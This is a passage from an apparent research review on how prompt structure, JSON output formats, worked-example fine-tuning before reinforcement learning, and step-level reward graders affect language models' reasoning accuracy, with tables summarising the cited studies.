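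A model's training may matter as much as its strength. *Proof of Time* (2026) found that a structured prompt tended to help Claude models, while GPT models did about the same or slightly worse and results for Gemini models varied. In *VeriInteresting* (2026), models specially trained in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, did well with simple prompts but substantially worse when they had to follow a set structure or write out their reasoning. These requirements may have conflicted with a practised method, as in the human research, but narrow training may also have made the models worse at following other instructions.

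### Guidance documents and worked examples

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, tested guidance on longer practical jobs. Their models worked as agents that could run commands and edit files. The 30 tasks came from SkillsBench, a benchmark that covers fields such as finance, healthcare and robotics and uses a program to check the finished work. SkillsBench also supplies expert-written skill documents that explain how to do each kind of job.

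Each model tried every task five times under each of six conditions. The conditions were no document, the official document, and four rewrites of it: general principles, a procedure, the same procedure with one worked example, and a detailed checklist. The table gives differences in pass rate in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
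| Official document minus no document | +36.0 (20.7 to 52.0) | +24.7 (12.7 to 38.0) |
| Procedure with a worked example minus procedure alone | +0.7 (−5.3 to 6.0) | +1.3 (−6.0 to 9.3) |
| Checklist minus principles | +0.7 (−10.0 to 12.0) | −6.7 (−14.7 to 0.7) |

Having a document made a large difference, but the study detected little or no effect from its form. The intervals for the worked example include both a modest benefit and a modest harm, and Xu and Wu calculate that their design could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 16 points. The documents also contained facts and conventions that the models may not have known, so the first row isn't evidence that strong models need to be told how to reason.

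We also can't learn much from these results about models that already do well, because without a document GPT-5.5 passed only 31% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 26%. The closest they come to showing harm is DeepSeek's lower score with a checklist. Xu and Wu suggest that detailed steps might duplicate or constrain the model's own planning, but they didn't test this, and chance could also explain the difference.

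DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed the reasoning model R1, says in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that examples in the prompt lowered the model's scores. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) turns this into advice to avoid examples on complex tasks, but it recommends templates such as "Step 1: Analyze the problem". If examples lower R1's scores and templates don't, guidance in general can't be the cause.

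Even for R1, examples help on some tasks. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 sorted Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment. It scored 76.8% with no examples and 91.3% with 30. Examples can show where one level ends and the next begins, which a model can't work out from the review alone.

In mathematics, a model is less likely to need examples to show what the task requires. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples gave recent models little or no advantage over the question alone, even when capable models such as R1 wrote the examples. Examples that give only answers can lower scores. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, reports that three such examples made scores notably worse in mathematics and science but helped most models with summaries and general questions. The paper suggests that the models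 copied the answer-only format and left out their reasoning.

### Why an answer field should come last

Fixed output formats can suppress reasoning in the same way. Developers often ask models to answer in JSON, a text format made of named fields that other software can read. The baker's problem from the start could have either of these outputs:

- `{"reasoning": "24 rolls; half leaves 12; a third of 12 is 4; 12 − 4 = 8", "answer": 8}`
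- `{"answer": 8, "reasoning": "24 rolls; half leaves 12; a third of 12 is 4; 12 − 4 = 8"}`

The two formats contain the same information, but a language model writes from left to right. If the reasoning field comes first, the model has already written "12 − 4 = 8" when it reaches the answer. If the answer field comes first, it has only the question to work from, unless it has reasoned somewhere else beforehand. The explanation it writes afterwards may look just as good but can no longer change the answer.

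Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) came across this problem in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, an early study of output formats. One of their tests, Last Letter, asks the model to join the last letters of several words. GPT-3.5 did much worse in JSON mode, an option that makes the model produce valid JSON, than when the prompt asked for JSON. Every JSON-mode output they inspected gave the answer before the reason.

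Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, later isolated the effect of leaving out written reasoning by testing GPT-4o on 100 hard mathematics problems. The model scored 56% with a short step-by-step prompt, 17% when the required JSON format had room only for an answer, and 59% when the format also had a field for reasoning. GPT-4o-mini fell to 10% when the interface forced it to submit its answer through a software function, because in practice it then wrote no reasoning first.

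Ordinary instructions can cause the same problem without JSON. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a reasoning template that worked well alone but lost its benefit inside a longer prompt that also included an instruction to give the conclusion first.

### The dispute over JSON

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions damage reasoning, and that stricter ones usually do more damage. On GSM8K, when the prompt asked for JSON with specified fields, GPT-3.5's score fell from 76% to 49%, Llama 3 8B's (a small open model) from 75% to 49%, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 87% to 23%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's stayed at 89%. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku scored about as well as in plain text. On classification tasks, where the model chooses from a fixed list, JSON often did as well as plain text or better.

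Some of those losses may have nothing to do with reasoning. Tam and colleagues record parsing errors, meaning output that software couldn't read, in 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers on GSM8K. These errors could account for most of its loss. GPT-3.5 had almost no parsing errors, so its loss needs another explanation.

In *Say What You Mean*, a reply from the company .txt, Kurt blamed the prompts and the marking. The JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B on Last Letter included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields, whereas the plain-text prompt described the required output in detail. The original researchers had used a second language model to extract the answers. When Kurt marked one set of their recorded plain-text outputs in three ways, the scores were 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the second model and 61% with more flexible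 patterns.

Kurt then reran the tests on Llama 3 8B with clearer prompts. For the Last Letter task, the prompt included an example in the required format, with the reasoning field before the answer.

| Test | Free text | Enforced format |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last Letter | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt claims that enforcing a format improves performance, but the differences are too small to establish that. Last Letter has only 150 questions, so the standard error of its 4-point gain is about 5 points. Kurt's company also develops tools for enforcing formats. Even so, after the rerun it is hard to attribute this model's original losses to JSON itself.

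### Which models lose accuracy

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compares more broadly, testing ten models on four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). With separate thinking switched off, all six open-weight models lost accuracy on average across mathematics, science and logic. Qwen3-32B's average fell 5.8 points from 67.1% when the prompt requested a format, and 8.0 points when the software also blocked every token that would break the format. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, gained 1 to 3 points when the prompt requested a format but the software didn't enforce it.

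Lee and colleagues found that asking for a format caused most of the harm. Of 39 combinations of open-weight model, test and format with a significant effect, 36 showed the effect before the format was enforced. Most formatted answers were shorter than free-form ones, and models were most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one when the format greatly changed the length. In one exception, enforcing XML cut GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score by 59 points, because the model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem.

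Fan tried to separate the effect of JSON from the effect of a more demanding prompt. One prompt required a restatement of the problem, the known values, an approach, and steps with checks in ordinary prose, while another required the same content in JSON. The table gives average scores on the 100 hard mathematics problems over three runs.

| Model | Short step-by-step prompt | Detailed procedure in prose | Detailed procedure in JSON |
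|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The prose column shows the effect of requiring a procedure without a special format. The procedure lowered Haiku's and GPT-4o-mini's scores by about 8 points each but left Sonnet's almost unchanged, which is the opposite of expertise reversal. On GSM8K, where all four models scored at least 90% with the short prompt, JSON did not significantly change any model's score. Fan argues that keeping track of brackets and fields competes with the reasoning, so a format does the most harm when a problem is already hard for the model.

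That explanation resembles cognitive load theory's account of badly laid-out worked examples. JSON brackets add work without helping the model understand the problem, so a model with little spare capacity should suffer most. Expertise reversal concerns guidance that contains knowledge, so it doesn't apply to a bare format.

However, most of Haiku's 36-point loss came from a cap on answer length. Fan had capped answers at 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON answers reached the cap. With a cap of 8,192, Haiku scored 84%, about 5 points below its free score. GPT-4o-mini never reached the cap, and raising it hardly changed the score. Sonnet's apparent immunity is also less certain than the table suggests. In a separate batch with the same detailed JSON, it scored 93% at first, but 60% and 63% in later reruns. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, since Sonnet's other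 scores stayed stable, but an outsider can't check that.

Strong models may still lose a little on problems near their limit. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the study, solved 96.2% of 133 competition problems when answering freely and 91.0% in JSON, a loss of seven problems that could be chance (p = 0.09). By contrast, Lee and colleagues found that formats raised the scores of GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast on logic puzzles, in some cases by more than 10 points. The models' free answers often contained real reasoning errors, and they seemed to work through the clues more reliably with the template. A format can therefore help a capable model if it prompts necessary work that the model tends to skip.

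### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Developers can often get both free reasoning and a fixed format by asking for the reasoning first and then the format. Tam and colleagues had models answer in ordinary language and then convert the answer to the required format, which was nearly as accurate as using ordinary language alone. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) combines the two stages in a single response by letting the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, then enforcing the format.

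On the hard mathematics problems, Fan found that reasoning first raised Haiku's score from 54% to 82% and GPT-4o-mini's from 37% to 57%. With the short step-by-step prompt, they scored 89% and 60%. Lee and colleagues used two separate calls and didn't mention a format in the first. This did significantly better than single-call formatting in 42 of 72 comparisons and worse in 2, but it roughly doubles the number of tokens and makes the user wait longer.

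Reasoning models can do this within one call. With thinking switched on, formats reduced the open-weight models' performance little or not at all on most of the reasoning tests, even though the prompt requested the format from the start. At most 3% of the sentences in their thinking mentioned the format. Switching thinking on significantly improved results in 43 of the 72 comparisons, but worsened them in 11, mostly on logic puzzles. Opus 4.7's JSON score on the competition problems also rose with thinking, from 91.0% to 94.7%.

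Thinking first helped much less with writing. Lee and colleagues asked models to write documents in LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting, and had another model judge the quality. Qwen3-8B's score fell by 13.7 points without thinking and by 11.9 with it, and the prose was still worse after the researchers removed the markup. Writing freely first and converting the text afterwards reduced the loss to 6.1 points without thinking and 4.1 with it. A model can do the difficult part of a mathematics problem before it starts on the format, but much of the work of writing is choosing the words that the reader will see.

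## Worked solutions given before reinforcement learning

The closest machine equivalent of giving a student worked examples is to fine-tune a model on worked solutions, train it with reinforcement learning, and then test it without the solutions. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with atmospheric science problems in *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*. They randomly assigned the number of worked solutions the model saw for each type of problem.

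### A formula outside its range

Many formulas in physics are approximations that hold only under certain conditions, which physicists call a regime. When the concentration of carbon dioxide rises from C₀ to C, the extra heating is roughly S(C − C₀), where S is the heating per unit of concentration. This works for a small rise, but over a large one each extra unit adds less heating than the one before, and the right formula is S·C₀·ln(C/C₀). For a rise from 280 to 290 parts per million, the first formula gives 0.191 watts per square metre and the second gives 0.188. For a doubling to 560, they give 5.35 and 3.71, so the first formula is 44% too high.

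Ran and colleagues wrote matching problems for 72 physical mechanisms, some where the standard formula holds and some where it doesn't. The models had to write a short program that computed the answer. All 16 configurations of open models scored lower where the formula doesn't hold, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Warning the models that the formula didn't hold recovered at most 8.4 points, but giving them the correct formula closed most of the gap.

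Even recognizing that the standard formula was invalid didn't help much. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much larger model, judged the formula invalid in 32% of the problems outside the formula's regime. Its wrong answers still matched the formula's result about as often when it had judged the formula invalid (53%) as when it had judged it valid (52%).

### Why reward alone can't teach a missing step

Ran and colleagues sampled eight programs per problem and gave 1 point for a right answer. Because reinforcement learning compares each attempt with its group's average, the update has nothing to reinforce if all eight fail. It needs a group with both right and wrong answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of such a group is

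1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸.

That is 57% when p is 0.1, 4% when p is 0.005, and zero when the model never succeeds.

The results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, broadly fit this explanation. A mechanism counted as learned if accuracy outside the regime reached 50%.

| Share of correct attempts before training | Mechanisms learned |
|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | 6 of 32 |
| 0.5% to 2% | 10 of 14 |
| 2% to 10% | 7 of 9 |
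| Over 10% | 10 of 10 |

For 14 mechanisms, the model got no right answers in 1,280 attempts before training, and it did not learn 13 of these in any run that started directly with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the model for another 200 steps on eight mechanisms it had failed to learn, and it still learned none of them. For seven of the eight, none of about 8,500 attempts earned a reward.

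The barrier isn't absolute. The newer Qwen3.5-9B learned two of the five mechanisms it had never solved in the initial sample, possibly because the sample had missed rare successes. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey, cites some work in which fine-tuning adds new routes to a solution and reinforcement learning reduces their number, and other work in which reinforcement learning produced new solutions. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a way around the problem by rewarding each step for its similarity to an expert's step. The model can then receive a reward without reaching the right answer, but the reward also favours the expert's way of working.

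### Randomising the worked examples

Ran and colleagues next selected 17 mechanisms that Qwen3-8B rarely or never solved and had not learned from rewards alone. To make a worked example, they gave the model the correct formula, had it write a program, and checked that the program worked inside and outside the standard formula's regime. They then removed the formula from the problem, so it entered the training data only as part of the program.

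Each mechanism received a randomly assigned number of examples (0, 1, 2 or 4) in a warm-up, a short round of supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning that followed was the same for all mechanisms. Two runs with separate random assignments produced 34 observations.

Final accuracy outside the regime was 61.3 percentage points higher with examples than without (95% interval 38.5 to 82.9). The model learned the mechanism in 16 of the 26 cases with examples and in none of the 8 without. Six mechanisms had examples in one run but not in the other. For four of them, accuracy reached about 100% with examples and stayed at 0% without, and none showed the opposite pattern.

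Much of the improvement came during reinforcement learning. With one example, accuracy rose from 3.3% after the warm-up to 55.0% at the end. With four, it rose from 50.6% to 87.5%. The examples made some early successes possible, and reinforcement learning made them more reliable.

The formula had no clear effect when the training data stated it in a sentence instead of using it in a program. Accuracy changed by 6.5 points, with an interval from −9.0 to 20.0. The models never reproduced the sentence word for word after the warm-up, so they may not have learned it.

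In a replication on another small model, Ministral 3 8B, the difference was 50.0 points, but the interval ran from −20.0 to 94.4 and the result missed the criterion the researchers had set in advance. Only three mechanisms served as controls without examples, and the model learned one of them anyway. The rest of the warm-up, which used the model's own solutions to standard problems, had already raised its success rate on that mechanism from zero to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

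The gains may also be narrow, because the test used the same problem templates with new numbers. On 46 separate problems, models trained with examples scored 19.0% and models trained without them scored 15.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those problems weren't matched to the mechanisms that the examples covered, so they are a weak test of transfer. Frontier models with thinking switched on scored 97–99% on the same problems.

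### Structure and content in long demonstrations

In another experiment, guidance helped only when it was based on the correct formula. Ran and colleagues used a second copy of Qwen3-8B, with the formula in its prompt, to guide the model token by token. Accuracy on seven mechanisms the model had never solved rose from 0 to 70.7%, but it stayed at 0 when the second copy had a different mechanism's formula.

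In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that content mattered much less in mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model whose solutions include false starts, checks and corrections. They then repeated the training with altered or incorrect solutions and averaged the scores on four mathematics tests.

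| Solutions used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Correct and intact | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| Final write-up only, no working | 49.5% |
| Working made of steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

The paper reports 56.7% for the model without this training, but the model's four scores average 54.2%. Measured from 54.2%, training on solutions with wrong answers preserved 8.9 points of the 12.1-point gain, whereas shuffling the steps removed most of the gain.

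The paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", overstates the findings. Randomizing every digit ruined the model's performance, and a solution that ends in a wrong answer can still contain many correct steps. The version published later in 2025, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, dropped the subtitle and more cautiously describes the gains from incorrect content as significant.

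In some cases, training on the altered solutions clearly taught the model to imitate reasoning only superficially. After training on shuffled steps, it began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. After training on solutions with 67% of the steps deleted, it used such words 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but scored 53.5%, slightly below the original model. When every sentence containing these words was removed from the training solutions, the model still scored 63.0%.

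Training on a standard set of short solutions lowered the model's average score from 54.2% to 43.8%, with losses on all four tests. On one of them, MATH500, its score fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. The demonstrations clearly harmed a capable model, but we would need to repeat the experiment on weaker models to call this expertise reversal.

Later work supports the finding about wrong answers and gives reasons for it. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compared training on 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 incorrect ones. The incorrect solutions produced most of the gain in mathematics that the correct ones did, and the results were also close in science, coding and general reasoning. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters often learned more from model-written solutions with wrong answers than from correct human ones. The model-written solutions were closer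 to the style of the models being trained and contained correct steps that could be reused. Paraphrasing the human solutions in a more familiar style made them more effective, while deliberately adding errors steadily lowered performance.

A solution can reach the right answer through faulty steps. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined a medical model before and after distillation (training on another model's outputs). On 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of faulty steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5% after distillation. Keeping only solutions with correct answers would not have revealed this increase.

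### Small models and strong teachers

A demonstration may also be too difficult for the model learning from it. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview with short ones by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. These are the average scores of five Qwen2.5 models on five tests.

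| Model size (parameters) | After long solutions | After short solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |

Llama models showed the same pattern, with long solutions becoming better than short ones somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Similarly, when solutions came from a 72-billion-parameter teacher instead of a 3-billion-parameter one, the smallest Qwen model scored 3.5 points lower and the largest scored 6.5 points higher. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.9 with a mixture of one fifth long and four fifths short solutions, which was better than with either alone.

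The stronger models benefited more from the elaborate examples, which appears to be the opposite of the classroom finding. But a long solution full of false starts doesn't necessarily give more guidance than a short, orderly one, and may leave more for the learner to work out. The comparison is also only between two kinds of training, so it doesn't show whether either is better than no training.

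*MiCoTA* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) responds to the problem by using medium-sized teachers and medium-length solutions. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also reports that weaker models imitate the wordiness of long solutions, while stronger ones learn procedures they can use elsewhere. In those experiments, performance on unfamiliar subjects fell and then recovered as training continued. Li, Yue and colleagues trained on their data for only two passes, so longer training might have narrowed some of the gaps.

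### When imitation hampers later training

Fine-tuning a model on demonstrations can make it learn less well from rewards afterwards. In *SFT or RL?*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, with or without first fine-tuning them on 25,000 step-by-step solutions. They averaged the scores over six tests of mathematical and logical reasoning about images.

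| Starting model | Reinforcement learning only | Solutions first |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct version | 32.5% | 19.8% |
| Base version | 30.7% | 25.7% |

The instruct version had scored 28.8% before this training, so the two stages together lowered its score. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model first trained on 10,000 solutions began reinforcement learning with a higher reward than one that was not (about 0.20, against 0.05) but ended with a lower one (about 0.35, against 0.5). Chen and colleagues argue that the model had learned "pseudo reasoning paths", which resemble an expert's reasoning but are often hesitant, uninformative or wrong, and that these limited what it tried during reinforcement learning.

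The demonstrations may have been unsuitable. DeepSeek-R1 wrote them without seeing the images, working from captions and other descriptions, and another model then rewrote the text. The researchers also selected the 25,000 solutions that two similar models were worst at predicting. According to *Shape of Thought*, solutions far from a model's own style are harder to learn from. The experiment therefore doesn't show that demonstrations in general are harmful.

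In other studies, demonstrations made reinforcement learning possible or more useful. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Llama3.2-3B learned substantially from reinforcement learning with few problems, noisy rewards, or rewards based on the majority answer only if it had first been fine-tuned on written reasoning. Fine-tuning on answers alone wasn't enough. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, trained small Llama models to analyse scientific arguments. Imitation produced the largest gains in recognising and classifying evidence, while the 3-billion-parameter model's improvement in detecting claims came almost entirely from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also gave R1 some demonstrations before its main reinforcement learning.

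### When supervised steps teach a general procedure

Takanami and Pehlevan analysed the question mathematically in a much simpler setting. Each task is to estimate D unknown weights in a linear relationship from L noisy examples. The teacher's chain of thought is a series of estimates from gradient descent, which starts at zero and repeatedly adjusts the estimate to reduce the error. A student model is trained on K of these steps for each of M tasks and learns to predict the next estimate from the current one. At test time it applies the learned rule for more than K steps.

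The student recovers the teacher's rule, and can continue correctly beyond K steps, if

M(K − 1)/D > max(1, D/L).

The formula has K − 1 because the first step always starts from zero, so that step contains no information about how to use an existing estimate. If there are 100 unknown weights and the teacher shows five steps per task, the student needs more than 25 tasks with 100 examples each. It needs more than 50 tasks if each has only 50 examples, because a task with fewer examples leaves more rules possible.

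When tasks contain too few examples (L < D), adding supervision can make long reasoning worse before making it better. With very little supervision, the student keeps adding nearly the same correction, and its squared error grows with the square of the number of steps. With somewhat more supervision, it learns to use its current estimate but does so incorrectly, so each error enlarges the next and the error grows exponentially. Still more supervision keeps the error bounded, and beyond the threshold the student follows the correct rule.

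These results assume that every teacher step is correct, that the data are random and normally distributed, and that D, L and M are all large. The student is a single simplified attention layer with one trainable matrix, and it receives only the current estimate. Takanami and Pehlevan found similar behaviour in small attention models that weren't restricted to one matrix, but none of the models used language. Developers can't use the threshold to decide how many solutions to collect.

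The reasoning behind it does suggest looking for demonstrations that rule out other procedures. A learner who sees only lists without repeated numbers can't tell whether the rule is to sort them or to remove duplicates and then sort. The carbon dioxide example is similarly ambiguous. The logarithmic formula works for both small and large rises, so a model can solve both problems by always using it, without learning when the simpler formula fails. Ran and colleagues found that training with examples did not clearly improve their models' ability to make that judgement.

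### Missing knowledge or low skill

The formula experiment suggests that missing knowledge explains which models benefit. Qwen3-8B wrote the example programs itself once it had the formula, so it already had the other skills the problems required. Greater general ability didn't always supply the missing knowledge. Qwen3.5-27B, three times the size of Qwen3.5-9B, never solved five of the mechanisms, and the smaller model also missed three of those. However, Ran and colleagues caution that a formula the model never produces may still be stored in its parameters.

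In 10 of the 26 cases with examples, the model still didn't learn the mechanism. In a later analysis of both models, each eventually learned every mechanism it had solved in at least 2% of attempts after the warm-up (22 of 22). The researchers chose that threshold after seeing the data, but the result suggests that an example has to produce some early successes for reinforcement learning to work.

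Long mathematical solutions seem to work differently. Li, Yue and colleagues compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one of them specialised in mathematics. The specialist had a much smaller disadvantage when learning from long solutions, so size alone can't explain the difficulty. But the specialist is also better at mathematics in general, so the comparison doesn't separate knowledge from skill. Here, the demonstrations were less useful to the model that knew less, probably because long solutions require basic knowledge that they don't state, whereas the programs contained the missing formula.

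Li, Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on long solutions improved models about as much as taking the best of 2 to 16 attempts by the original model. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of a set of olympiad problems even with eight attempts, and gained little from the fine-tuning. The long solutions seem mainly to have helped models solve problems they could already solve with repeated attempts.

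Neither kind of study fully tests expertise reversal. Ran and colleagues gave examples only for formulas the model rarely or never produced. To find out whether the same examples harm a model that already has the knowledge, researchers would also have to randomise them for formulas it uses reliably.

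## Grading each step of a mathematical solution

Training on worked solutions gives a model steps to imitate, whereas a step grader grades each step the model writes itself, so in principle the model can use any sound method. Step graders worked well for models that wrote short solutions and rarely rechecked them. But a leading step grader mostly failed to help on solutions from reasoning models, which make false starts and correct them.

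### Similar answers, different rates of faulty reasoning

Uesato and colleagues compared process and outcome supervision on the GSM8K word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. For process supervision, they fine-tuned it on human-written solutions. For outcome supervision, they had the model write 96 solutions to each training problem, fine-tuned it on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. In the test, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer.

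The two versions got similar shares of the problems wrong, 22.3% with process supervision and 23.5% with outcome supervision, down from 41.5% before either kind of training. Human annotators checked 200 solutions from each version that reached the right answer. They found faulty reasoning in 11.4% of the solutions after process supervision and 19.8% after outcome supervision. The annotators often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The rates are 4.8% and 7.9% if we count only the solutions that both annotators faulted, and 18.0% and 31.7% if we count those that at least one faulted.

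Uesato and colleagues also trained two graders to help choose among the 96 solutions. The answer grader learned to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, and the step grader learned from human judgments of individual steps. Each solution's score was its weight in the vote. These are the results for the model trained on human solutions.

| How the solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
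|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both graders helped, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The step grader started as a copy of the answer grader and was trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions, so a large difference was unlikely. The answer grader had also partly learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels it was trained to predict only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the final answer internally. They caution that this may not hold in other domains, where faulty steps can more easily lead to a good result.

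The scores were also useful for deciding when not to answer. When the system with the step grader declined the 30% of problems where its chosen solution scored lowest, its error rate on the rest was 2.7% instead of 14.1%.

### 800,000 step labels

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4 before its chat training), harder problems and far more labels. Human labellers gave 800,000 labels to steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. They marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label covered steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful.

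Labellers judged whether each step was correct and sensible, not its style or layout. The researchers mainly chose solutions that their current grader rated highly but ended in a wrong answer, because each contained a mistake the grader had missed.

For the main test, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and each grader picked one solution per problem. In a second test, the graders chose among 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams.

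| How the solution was chosen | MATH problems solved | Exam questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Answer grader | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Step grader | 78.2% | 72.9% |

The step grader's lead over the answer grader on MATH grew as the number of solutions increased. Its 5.8-point lead is about twice the standard error with 500 problems, and it had a similar advantage on the exam questions.

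However, the answer grader learned from about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, while the step grader learned from the deliberately misleading ones. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large step grader replaced the human labellers and several small graders learned from identical solutions. Graders that learned where the first mistake was did best, followed by those that learned only whether the large grader had found any mistake, and then those that learned only whether the final answer was right. Knowing where the first mistake was therefore helped beyond the benefit of catching right answers reached by faulty reasoning.

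An alignment tax is the performance lost by making an AI system safer. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* describes this tax as negative, "at least in the math domain", because the method that rewards reasoning people endorse also gave better answers. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because Lightman and colleagues used the graders only to select finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. They also didn't measure whether people found the selected solutions easier to follow. The result shows that judging steps is a good way to choose among solutions a model has written freely, which is different from requiring the model to reason in an approved way.

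### Turning step scores into one score

To compare whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores p₁, p₂, …, pₙ into one number. There are three common rules:

- Product: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the steps before it, this is the probability that they all are.
- Minimum: the lowest of the scores, so the solution is rated by its weakest step.
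- Last step: pₙ alone.

Suppose a model makes a mistake in the second step of a solution, corrects it in the third and reaches the right answer. A competing solution reaches the wrong answer and contains a mistake that the grader only vaguely detects.

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired mistake, right answer | 0.9, 0.2, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
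| Unrepaired mistake, wrong answer | 0.8, 0.7, 0.75, 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The product and the minimum both select the wrong answer, even though the grader scored every step of the repaired solution sensibly. The last-step rule selects the right one, but it works only if the grader lowers the last score when an earlier mistake still affects the result. Otherwise, a solution that is nonsense until a plausible final line could still score well.

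Multiplying the step scores also penalises long solutions. If every step scores 0.98, a solution with four steps gets 0.92 and one with 50 steps gets 0.36. In their own test, Lightman and colleagues found little difference between multiplying the scores, which solved 78.2% of the problems, and taking the lowest score, which solved 77.6%.

The best rule for combining step scores also depends on what the scores mean. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team built a widely used step grader, and compares human labels with automatic ones. Automatic labels depend on whether continuations from a step succeed, so a grader trained on them predicts whether the solution will eventually reach the right answer. Multiplying these predictions makes little sense because each one already takes the earlier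 steps into account.

In their tests, a grader trained on 3 million automatic labels picked a right answer 66.9% of the time when it ranked solutions by the score of the last step, 65.5% when it used the product of the step scores, and 64.0% when it used the lowest step score. A grader trained on the labels from Lightman and colleagues did slightly better with the lowest score (65.6%) than with the product (64.9%) or the last step (64.7%).

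### A majority vote becomes hard to beat

By 2025, models had improved and step graders added less, even on conventional solutions. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct write eight solutions to each problem in seven tests. Choosing the most common answer was right 66.2% of the time on average. The team's own step grader, of similar size, reached 67.6%, but the nine others they tried all did worse than the majority vote, at 61.6% to 64.9%. One of those nine was trained on the human labels that had worked so well on GPT-4.

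The advantage over answer graders had also shrunk. Qwen's larger step grader scored 69.3%, and its answer grader of the same size scored 68.9%. This may be partly because these graders had only eight solutions to choose from. Lightman and colleagues also saw smaller gains with fewer solutions.

Selecting right answers is an imperfect test of a step grader, though, because it counts only the final answer. A grader can lose points for correctly marking down a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions with right answers, and they found faulty steps in 5.1% of those for GSM8K, 11.9% for MATH, and, in two harder collections, 27.4% for OlympiadBench and 43.4% for Omni-MATH.

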